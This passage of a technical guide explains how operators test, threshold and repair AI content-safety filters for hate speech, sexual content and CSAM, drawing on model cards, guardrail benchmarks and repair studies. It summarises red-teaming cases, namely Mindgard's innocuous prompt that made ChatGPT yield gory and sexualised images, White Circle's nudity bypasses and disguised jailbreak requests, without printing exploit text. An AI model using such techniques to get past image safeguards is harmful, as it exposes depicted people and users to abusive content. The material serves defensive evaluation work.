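A user who runs open weights at home controls the prompt, the adapter and any checker, so no company can enforce a filter there. Cleaned training data still limits what the generator can draw, and suppressing concepts in the model may work against people who don't retrain it. Otherwise, the law can punish the user, and platforms that host the picture can take it down once the person in it finds out.

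## Measuring a filter and choosing its threshold

The operator of a model's safety filters has to know how often each filter fails and choose the score at which it acts. Published test results are less useful for this than they seem, because they usually average over many harms and because they come from test sets in which prohibited content is far more common than in real use.

### Designing the test

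A team sets its test items aside until the filter is finished and groups them by harm. Hate speech needs separate groups for threats, dehumanising language, slurs and demeaning stereotypes, and sexual content needs separate groups for text and pictures.

The set also needs two samples of allowed content. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the filter will wrongly flag ordinary requests. Harmless look-alikes, such as a breast-screening leaflet or a news report that quotes a slur, show whether the filter has learned the rule or only the vocabulary. The team should report the two false positive rates separately. If a filter wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary requests and 30% of look-alikes, and one allowed request in 200 is a look-alike, it flags only 0.35% of allowed requests overall, but 43% of those false flags are on look-alikes, from people asking about their health, reporting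 abuse or doing something similar.

A filter should get credit for a borderline pair only if it labels both items correctly. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of posts, each with one post that uses a slur as an attack and another that contains the same slur in a victim's account. A filter that flags every slur would label half of the 200 posts correctly but get no pair right. PolicyShiftBench scores images under opposite policies in the same way.

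When a filter learns from eight examples, the team should repeat the whole test with other sets of eight. If five sets drawn at random from the pool give recalls of 84%, 79%, 88%, 71% and 83%, the mean is 81% and the standard deviation is about 6 points. Reporting only the 88% would be misleading. The spread also shows how much recall could change when a moderator swaps a few examples.

### What an average hides

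The table shows an invented test with 1,000 prohibited items. The filter also wrongly flags 50 allowed ones.

| Harm | Prohibited items | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning stereotypes | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Adult material, on a service that bans it | 390 | 371 | 95% |
| Threats of violence | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94% |

The filter's F1 is 94.6%, and it would have been 95.1% if the filter had caught all ten threats. Half a point is easy to overlook in a ranking of filters, but here it is the difference between missing nearly every threat and missing none. Averaging the three recalls with equal weight gives 67%, which exposes the problem, but with forty categories the same failure would lower the average much less. A team should set a minimum recall for each severe harm and reject any filter that falls short, whatever its average.

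Real results also vary by type of harm. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, described earlier, 1.09% of all hostile prompts ended in a prohibited image with the Sunburst model, but the rate was 2.86% for wrongdoing, a category that covers violent and nonviolent crime.

### How much a small test can prove

Splitting the results by type of harm leaves fewer items in each group, so a difference of a few images can change a rate severalfold. On hostile sexual prompts, the share that ended in a prohibited image fell from 2.07% with ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, with four prohibited images from the first model and one from the second.

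A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For one failure in 193, an exact interval runs from about 0.01% to almost 3%. OpenAI compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which their results differed. At best, Sunburst fixed three of the four failures and added none. If the versions were equally safe, three differing results would all favour the same version 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, so this result could easily be due to chance. OpenAI found no significant difference in prohibited images for any harm.

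A score of zero needs the same caution. Sunburst's rate for extremist content was 0.00%, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. When n items produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3 ÷ n, which is nearly 8% for 39 prompts. A team that wants to claim a false positive rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 allowed items without a single false flag, and more if many of the items are near-copies of one another.

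### When prohibited requests are rare

If 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 requests are prohibited, a filter with 95% recall catches 950 of them. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 allowed requests.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Review time at one minute per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 182 hours |
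| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% | 32 hours |

More than nine in ten flags are wrong in the first row, and about half in the second. On a test set that is half prohibited, the filter in the first row would have a precision of 99%. The general formula is

precision = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of requests that are prohibited, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Recall and the false positive rate carry over from a test to a service if the items are similar. Precision and F1 don't, because they depend on π, so a team has to estimate π from its own traffic before it can predict how many reviewers it needs.

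A filter with low precision can still be useful if a flag only sends a picture to a reviewer, because a precision of 8.7% is much better than the 0.1% that a random sample would yield. The same filter would be intolerable if a flag closed the user's account.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is prohibited. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false flag). Blocking is the cheaper choice when the first is larger, which works out as

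p > C(false flag) ÷ [C(false flag) + C(miss)]

If a debating forum considers wrongly removing a post as bad as letting an insult through, it should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to contain an insult. If it considers missing a threat of violence 99 times as bad as wrongly removing a post, its threshold for threats should be 1%.

Missing CSAM does even more harm, and the harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. Withholding a picture until a trained specialist has looked at it delays an innocent user, so the threshold for withholding should be very low. Reporting that user to the police could ruin their life, so a person should confirm every flag before it leads to a report.

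The formula requires real probabilities, and a filter's score is rarely one. Suppose a score is accurate on a test set in which half the items are prohibited, so nine in ten items that score 0.9 are violations, or odds of 9 to 1. On a service where one request in 1,000 is prohibited, those odds must be multiplied by 1 ÷ 999, which gives a probability of 0.9%. An item on that service would have to score 0.999 to have a 50% probability of being a violation.

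A team that doesn't trust its scores as probabilities can choose a threshold by counting errors instead. Suppose the filter from the last example, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate at a higher threshold. Per million requests, the higher threshold misses 150 more prohibited items but raises 8,991 fewer false flags. The lower threshold is better only if a miss does at least 8,991 ÷ 150, or about 60, times as much harm as a false flag. This suggests using the same filter with the higher threshold for insults and the lower one for threats.

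Human review adds a third option, so the filter needs two thresholds. Suppose a review carries a penalty of 1, a miss 100 and a false block 5, and reviewers are always right. Passing an item then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability that it is harmful is below 1%, and blocking it does when that probability is above 80%. Everything in between should go to a reviewer. The penalties are value judgements, and people will dispute them, but a written ratio is easier to dispute than a threshold of 0.37 chosen because it looked reasonable.

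When OpenAI released its image generator in March 2025, it didn't allow edits to realistic pictures of children. It tuned a classifier to label doubtful cases "child". In a test that included 1,113 realistic pictures of children, the classifier labelled 97% of them correctly, but one in five of the images it labelled "child" didn't show a child. As a result, some young-looking adults couldn't edit their own photographs.

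### The price of an extra safeguard

Adding a second safeguard has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, because content has to pass both. OpenAI's comparison of the same generator with and without the chat model's refusals, mentioned earlier, also covers conversations that software wrote to probe the policy. In those conversations, adding refusals raised not_unsafe, the share of tests without a prohibited output, from 0.969 to 0.975. It also lowered not_overrefuse, the share of permitted requests that the system didn't refuse, from 0.899 to 0.830. The table restates these and other OpenAI results as error rates.

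| Test | Prohibited output, filters only | With refusals added | Wrongly refused, filters only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, all harms | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Automated, erotic content | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Human testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Realistic scenarios, all harms | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the first row, for every 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted requests, the refusals prevent 6 prohibited outputs and block 69 permitted requests. By the reasoning above, they are worthwhile only if a prohibited image is at least 11.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most services would accept that ratio for erotic images of real people, but probably not for mildly rude cartoons. The gain on erotic content is also uncertain, since the human testers' set had 364 examples and the improvement amounts to about three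 of them.

The last row suggests a much better trade-off, one wrong refusal per prohibited output avoided. OpenAI meant these prompts to represent production traffic, but they led to prohibited outputs more often than the hostile tests did, which makes it doubtful that they resemble everyday traffic. In everyday traffic, permitted requests vastly outnumber prohibited ones, so even a small rise in the rate of wrong refusals affects many people.

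OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no equivalent of not_overrefuse, so an operator would need a separate test to learn whether the safeguards block a request for an anatomy poster.

### Comparing ready-made filters

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares text filters from several companies, along with two general language models given a short instruction to act as filters. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes at least four of the filters. It describes its analysis as independent and has published the prompts it used, so others can check the work.

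Each filter classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts used | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts, harmful and harmless |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts |

The headline score is the unweighted average of a filter's F1 on the three datasets, so XSTest counts as much as a dataset eleven times its size. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both sets would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest but only about 70% on ToxicChat, where a much larger share of messages is harmless and the filter therefore makes more false flags for each correct one. Artificial Analysis therefore also charts recall against specificity,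 the share of allowed items that a filter lets through.

The filters worked from different rules on sexual content. NVIDIA's prompt for one of its filters lists "Sexual" as an unsafe category. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard prohibits sexual content only if it is exploitative, non-consensual or about minors, and lists a love scene between adults as safe. The guideline that Artificial Analysis wrote for ShieldGemma, a Google filter, doesn't mention sexual content. Part of any gap between these filters may therefore come from how well each rule matched the datasets' labels.

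Artificial Analysis concludes that no filter is best for everyone. It advises social platforms and creative tools to lean towards letting content through, and child safety tools to lean towards catching it. That advice is too coarse, because one social platform has to deal with both insults and CSAM and needs to make this choice separately for each harm. The comparison also covers only users' prompts, not images or model answers, and it doesn't separate hate speech from sexual content. A team can use it to shortlist filters and then test them on its own items.

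### Errors by dialect, identity and skin tone

Filters also make more errors for some people than for others. In the dialect study mentioned earlier, one of the filters that Sap, Card and colleagues trained wrongly labelled as offensive 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers. To check its own filter for this, a team needs to measure the false positive rate separately for each dialect, using allowed posts labelled by people who know that dialect.

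The samples have to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. If a filter flags 12 of 100 allowed posts in one dialect and 6 of 100 in another, the 95% interval for the difference is 6 points plus or minus 8, which includes zero. With 1,000 posts in each dialect and the same rates, the interval is 6 points plus or minus 2.5, which excludes zero.

Functional tests find more specific faults by checking one ability at a time, such as recognising a threat or leaving a reclaimed slur alone, with short posts written for the purpose. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a set of 3,728 such posts covering 29 abilities and used it to test two BERT-based filters, Google's Perspective and another commercial filter. The BERT-based filters and Perspective flagged most of the posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

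Many of the HateCheck posts are templates in which only the name of the targeted group changes. One of the BERT filters misclassified posts about women roughly twice as often as posts about other groups, while Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group. Such templates are especially useful for testing a filter adapted from a few examples, because eight examples can't mention every protected group. The team can fill the templates with groups that the examples left out and see whether recall drops. A failed functional test shows that the filter has a fault, but a filter that passes may still misclassify real posts, which are longer and messier than templates.

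For pictures, a team can compare error rates across people with different skin tones. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* for commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They weren't safety filters, but a filter that has to determine whether a picture shows a real person, or a child, also analyzes faces and bodies. A team should test such a filter on lawful pictures grouped by skin tone, apparent age and apparent sex.

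### Testing for CSAM without the images

An ordinary team cannot run any of these tests for CSAM. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists 15 open problems, several of which concern this difficulty. In addition to the legal ban described earlier, access to the data is restricted, so no standard test set exists. There is also no public benchmark for filters that detect harmful prompts and outputs. Prompts that researchers invent may not resemble what offenders write, and looking at the material can traumatise people.

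The team can still test the rest of the system without using anything illegal. It can put the fingerprint of a harmless picture, such as a photo of a mug, on a private test list, upload resized and compressed copies, and check that the service withholds them, restricts access to them and alerts the right staff. It can also make a test version of the classifier return a high score for the same picture and follow the case to the point where the service would send a report. Faults in these steps let abusive material through however accurate the classifier is.

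A team can test the parts of a detector on lawful material, using ordinary, licensed photographs of clothed children and adults for the age classifier and lawful adult pictures for the nudity detector. If the age classifier misses 3% of children and the nudity detector misses 5% of nudity, a system that needs both signals misses at most 8%, even if the two never fail on the same picture. But these error rates, and therefore the 8% limit, may not hold for abusive images, which can be darker, blurrier or differently framed.

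For generators, Kale and colleagues recommend research on proxy data, meaning harmless substitutes for the real material, and on audits that don't produce images. For instance, researchers could test whether a method stops a generator from combining two concepts by using zebras and bicycles, and check that the generator still draws each separately. Success would show that the method can work, but not that it has stopped the generator from combining children and nudity.

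Only organisations with lawful access to real child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can measure a filter's recall on it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's data, performance and limits, for a new classifier that detects previously unknown CSAM. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. They call the card the first of its kind in a field where companies have published very little.

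OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* also gives the 48% as a reduction in images that need review. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI annuncia un tool per rilevare i CSAM* instead report 48% fewer false positives.

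The two readings give different numbers. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 300. False flags would fall 69%, from 700 to 220, so the misreading understates the improvement. Precision would rise from 30% to 58%, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The estimate doesn't measure the classifier's recall, because it compares the classifier with another tool that also misses abusive images.

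Early users of the classifier measured different things. At fal, a company that runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, Newsroom America reports. This is the precision for high-confidence flags only, and it would be lower for all flags or on a service with less abuse. SafetyKit, a moderation company, measured recall for one kind of material and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

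The card's most troubling result is that detection rates differ by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, making a miss two and a half to four times as likely. They point out that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that other companies' classifiers might do better or worse, since their makers publish no such figures. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but also raise more false flags. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to guess each child's race, so better training data is more promising.

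OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must have a way to review flagged content and report it to the National Center. An organisation that qualifies can measure the classifier's precision on its own service by having trained reviewers record which flags were right, without building a collection of test images.

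## Finding what a filter misses and repairing it

To repair a filter, an operator has to find the prohibited items it missed and work out why it missed them.

Reading a random sample is a slow way to find what a filter misses. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 prohibited requests in a million, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate passes about 989,000 requests, of which 50 are prohibited. A reviewer who checks 480 of the passed requests a day would find a prohibited one about every six weeks. The operator still needs random samples to estimate recall, but will find misses faster in user reports, in posts that moderators removed by hand, and in items on which two safeguards disagree.

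The table sorts leaks by cause.

| Cause | Sign | Layer that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter knows the language poorly | Users report many posts in a language in which the filter flags few | A translation step before the filter, or a reviewer who speaks the language |
| The expression is coded or new | Reports cluster around a word that the filter scores as harmless | Human review, then an updated policy |
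| The harm builds up over several turns | Every message scores low, but a reviewer who reads the whole conversation finds a violation | The guarded model's refusals, or a filter that reads the conversation |
| Image and text are harmful only together | Users report a picture under some captions but not others | A single filter that reads both |
| Filter and generator read a request differently | The input filter passes requests whose results the output filter or a user flags | The output filter |

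Hate speech and sexual content also get through when fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals or when a host offers a model without a filter, but repairing a filter solves neither problem.

### Languages the filter knows poorly

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a filter for 132 languages that translates everything into English first. One program identifies the language, a second translates the text, and a model with 3 billion parameters judges the English version and explains its decision. To test the filter, they translated 500 chatbot answers into the other languages. It judged 97.2% of the English answers correctly, but only 70.4% across the 132 languages.

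They also compared X-Guard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which reads each language directly. The table gives accuracy.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

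X-Guard was 12 points better than Llama Guard in Hindi and 17 points worse in French. Across the seven languages other than English, Llama Guard was ahead by about 1.5 points on average. An operator could test both approaches and choose one for each language. Translation is most useful for languages that no filter can process directly.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced X-Guard's low scores in several languages to translation failures, though a poor translation doesn't always stop the filter from catching harm. One test message in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, was about burning down local government offices. The translation described damage to a building's foundations instead, and X-Guard still marked it unsafe. But they concede that the filter has trouble with native slang and with harm specific to a culture, and hate speech depends heavily on both. Their test probably understates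 this weakness, because answers translated from English contain little local slang.

The comparison also favours X-Guard somewhat, because X-Guard was trained on labels from the same panel of language models that produced the labels treated as correct in the comparison. No person checked the labels used in the comparison.

### Coded and new expressions

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the security company Sangfor runs for its clients, and the filter's errors in the spring of 2026. Some errors involved new content in ordinary language. For example, the filter had never learned to recognise requests that facilitate gambling, and it caught only 43% of them while flagging 18% of harmless messages about gambling.

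Other failures occurred when known kinds of harmful content were written in a style new to the filter. With one such style, the filter caught 97% of the harmful messages but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. New wording can therefore make a filter block harmless messages as well as let harmful ones through, and an operator who checks only for missed harmful messages won't notice the over-blocking.

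To find new content before anyone has named it, Ming and colleagues turn each message x into a vector and measure how far it lies from the ten most similar training texts x′:

s(x) = average of [1 − cos(x, x′)]

A message's score is one minus the average of its ten cosines, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The system keeps messages that score higher than 99% of the training texts do when compared with one another. It then groups similar messages and sends each group of 30 or more to staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless trend or noise.

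This search may miss coded hate speech. A sentence that uses the name of a food to refer to an ethnic group can look much like a sentence about food, so its vector may lie close to those of harmless training texts. People in the targeted group are likely to recognise the code sooner, so their reports are especially valuable. A filter can also misclassify real posts that contain no coded language, as the fall in F1 on Mastodon posts showed.

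### Harm spread over several turns

A conversation can gradually become hateful or sexual, even if no single message violates the policy. A filter that scores messages one at a time can't detect this, whatever its threshold.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message solves the problem but requires more computation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 50 tokens each, scoring each message separately means processing 1,000 tokens, while rereading the conversation after every message means processing 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,500. Rereading after every fifth message reduces this to 2,500, but a harmful answer may reach the user before the next check.

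Good results on single messages don't carry over to conversations. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all of its clients' traffic takes that form. Ming and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. A chat service operator therefore needs a test set of whole conversations, including long harmless ones about abuse, sexual health or fiction.

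### Image and text together

Benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. Shieldstral averages an F1 of 83.8% on image benchmarks, but that is no evidence that it can recognise a hateful meme, because its developers ignored harm that arises only from the combination of image and text when they assigned labels.

When users report a meme, the operator should have one reviewer judge the picture without the caption and another judge the caption without the picture. If both find their half harmless, only a filter that receives the picture and caption together can catch the meme. If either half is a violation on its own, the filter for that half failed, and a combined filter may be unnecessary.

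### When filter and generator disagree

In May 2026, the British security firm Mindgard warned OpenAI that a harmless-looking request, which named no subject, led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) relays the BBC's account. The request contained little for a text filter to flag, but the generator responded with images that OpenAI prohibits.

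Malwarebytes points out that neither OpenAI's check on requests nor its check on finished pictures stopped this. OpenAI told the BBC that it had since added safeguards against this type of prompt and that it combines automated systems with human review.

The output filter is still the best place to catch such pictures, but it can misclassify them. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) reports that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual content.

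Newer image generators aren't necessarily safer. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* relays an October 2026 Ars Technica report on targeted tests by the security company White Circle. According to the report, current OpenAI and Google image models still produced prohibited nudity in these tests, in some cases more often than their predecessors did. Neither company had answered Ars Technica's questions. EURweb cautions that the results don't show how likely ordinary users are to encounter explicit images.

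### From rapid response to daily repair

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Rapid Response* that no filter would stop every attack. They proposed watching for failures and repairing the filter after seeing only a few. They tested this on six known ways of disguising harmful requests. For each, they gave the defender as few as one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 variants of it about other harmful subjects.

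One study compared five repairs: blocking requests that match text patterns, training the input filter further, using a simple classifier on text vectors, adding similar examples to the filter's prompt, and adding a protective text to each request. Further training worked best. With one example of each disguise, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new requests disguised in the same way, and by 93.6% for altered disguises that were not in the examples.

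When the filter trained only on the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both tests. Adding 1,000 variants per disguise reduced this to about 1.3%. The filter refused hardly any more harmless messages than before, but it had trained on messages from the same collection, so it might over-block more on a different service.

Later systems were designed to make such repairs routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a LoRA adapter when its detector flags an unusual prompt, and it kept its performance on familiar prompts. But Ming and colleagues found that the detector never flagged two new kinds of harmful content, because the messages looked ordinary. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on one of them was 19%.

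Sangfor's own system starts with at least 30 examples that staff have confirmed. Language models use them to write about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless, and the filter is retrained on a selection of these texts together with the data from earlier repairs. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Recall on the gambling requests rose from 43% to 99%, while the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

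Between April and June 2026, the system repaired 14 of 15 failures. The one it didn't repair was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the training texts are also weak. A filter may therefore be hardest to repair in the languages where it already performs worst. The developers evaluated their own product, and none of the six failures they describe in detail concerned hate speech or sexual content.

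### Repairing a hate-speech filter step by step

1. *Confirm the failure.* Staff run the item through the same version of the filter again and note its score. Two people label the item separately under the written policy. If they disagree, the policy needs work before the filter does.
2. *Write a rule or a label.* If the policy doesn't cover the case, its owner adds a sentence or a borderline example. If it does, the item becomes a labelled example. Each new violation needs an allowed partner that uses the same words innocently.
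3. *Generate variants under controlled access.* A language model writes variations of both, and staff discard the ones with wrong labels. Only a few named people can open the file, and the system records who did. This step is off limits for CSAM, and nobody should generate intimate images of real people for it.
4. *Update the prompt or adapter.* The team edits the prompt, or trains an adapter if there are hundreds of checked variants or the prompt is already long.
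5. *Retest old cases.* An update to one shared filter can reduce its accuracy on older categories, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns. The team therefore reruns the main test set and every earlier incident.
6. *Watch for new over-blocking.* The new version first runs beside the old one without acting on anything, and reviewers read the posts on which the two differ. After release, the team follows appeals about the words or subjects involved.

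Sangfor releases an update only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new problem and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier problem. Sangfor measures the drop from the previous version, so four updates in a row could pass while losing a total of 20 points on the same problem. Comparing each update with the best earlier version avoids this. A team should also set separate limits for recall and the false positive rate.

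If the new version blocks 60 posts that the old one passed, and reviewers find that 15 of them are violations, the repair wrongly removes three posts for every additional violation it catches. A service might accept that ratio for threats of violence but not for mild contempt.

### What can go wrong with a repair

A repair can fit its examples too closely. In tests by Peng and colleagues, text patterns cut the success of familiar disguises more than fifteenfold, but they worked much less well than the retrained filter when the disguise changed. Similarly, OpenAI's first block on the request that Mindgard reported was easy to get around, and small changes still got past the later safeguards, Nairametrics reports.

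It can also generalise too far. One report of a hateful joke about a religious festival might lead to a rule that blocks every joke about the festival. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, deal with this by giving each rule a confidence that grows with the evidence. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, the confidence is a low quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). With the 5% quantile and no contradictions, this simplifies to

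confidence = 0.05^(1 ÷ (s + 1))

A rule's confidence is 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.76 with ten and 0.91 with thirty, whereas a simple success rate would be 100% in all three cases. The filter uses a broad rule only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and it keeps narrower rules where similar cases have different labels.

The confidence score also limits the damage from false reports. On tests of privacy decisions and AI agents, the unrepaired filter had an average F1 of 0.82, and learning from correct reports raised it to 0.96. When Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, the average F1 was 0.92 with the confidence score and 0.85 without it.

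Malicious reports are rarely random. Thirty members of a hostile group could all report the same harmless word, or the posts of a person they want to silence, and the formula would count this as strong evidence. An operator should check whether the reporting accounts are connected and have staff read the posts before changing anything. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation at the start of each repair, partly to make the system harder to poison.

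Confirming what a filter missed exposes people to the material. In an article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, people who study intimate-image abuse warn that it can harm researchers as well as victims. Reviewers can start with a written description or a blurred, grey version of a picture and open the original only if the decision depends on it. Short shifts, a right to decline certain material and access to counselling also help. Grouping near-copies automatically means that a reviewer needs to see each picture only once.

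Even a fast repair comes too late to prevent the first harm. Peng and colleagues note that rapid response suits failures that each do little damage, but may be inadequate where a single output can cause serious harm. A forum may tolerate a day's delay in recognising a new insult, but a fabricated nude can spread in that time. The operator should therefore withhold doubtful images of real people until the filter is repaired.

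### A specimen incident log

This log records an invented failure on a discussion forum. The clause numbers come from the specimen rule for hate speech, and "[word]" stands for an ordinary food name.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Found | Day 1, 09:10. Fourteen reports from 12 accounts with no known connection. Three reported posts used [word] innocently. |
| Failure | Posts use [word] for an ethnic group and describe the group as an infestation. Text in restricted file. |
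| Policy | B1 and V2, severity 2. Two moderators agreed independently. |
| Filter | Version 7.2, prompt-based. First confirmed post scored 0.12; threshold 0.60. |
| Cause | Coded expression. |
| Extent | A search of the past 14 days found 410 posts with [word]: 38 violations and 372 innocent uses. The filter had passed 32 of the violations, which users viewed about 5,300 times. |
| Immediate action | Day 1, 11:00. Moderators removed the 32 posts. New posts with [word] go to human review. |
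| Data | Staff split the 410 posts into equal development and test halves, each with 19 violations and 186 innocent uses. |
| First repair | Added [word] to the policy's dated appendix and two violations to the prompt. On the development half, the filter caught the other 17 violations but flagged 52 innocent uses. Rejected. |
| Second repair | Added two innocent uses to the prompt. On the test half, it caught 17 of 19 violations (version 7.2: 3) and flagged 4 of 186 innocent uses (version 7.2: 1). |
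| Variants | A language model wrote 60 pairs, each with one violation and one innocent use. Staff rejected 8. The second repair judged both posts correctly in 47 of the other 52. |
| Old cases | Overall recall stayed at 84% and recall on threats at 96%. False positive rate on harmless look-alikes rose from 6% to 7%. |
| Trial | Days 3 to 5, beside version 7.2 without acting. Nine additional posts flagged: 7 correctly, 2 wrongly. |
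| Reviewer exposure | Four people shared the 410 posts, under two hours each. |
| Decision | Policy owner approved release as version 7.3 on day 6. Version 7.2 kept for rollback. |
| Still open | Both missed violations relied on a picture, so staff opened a separate incident for the image-and-text filter. Check appeals about [word] until day 20. Review the appendix entry after 90 days. |
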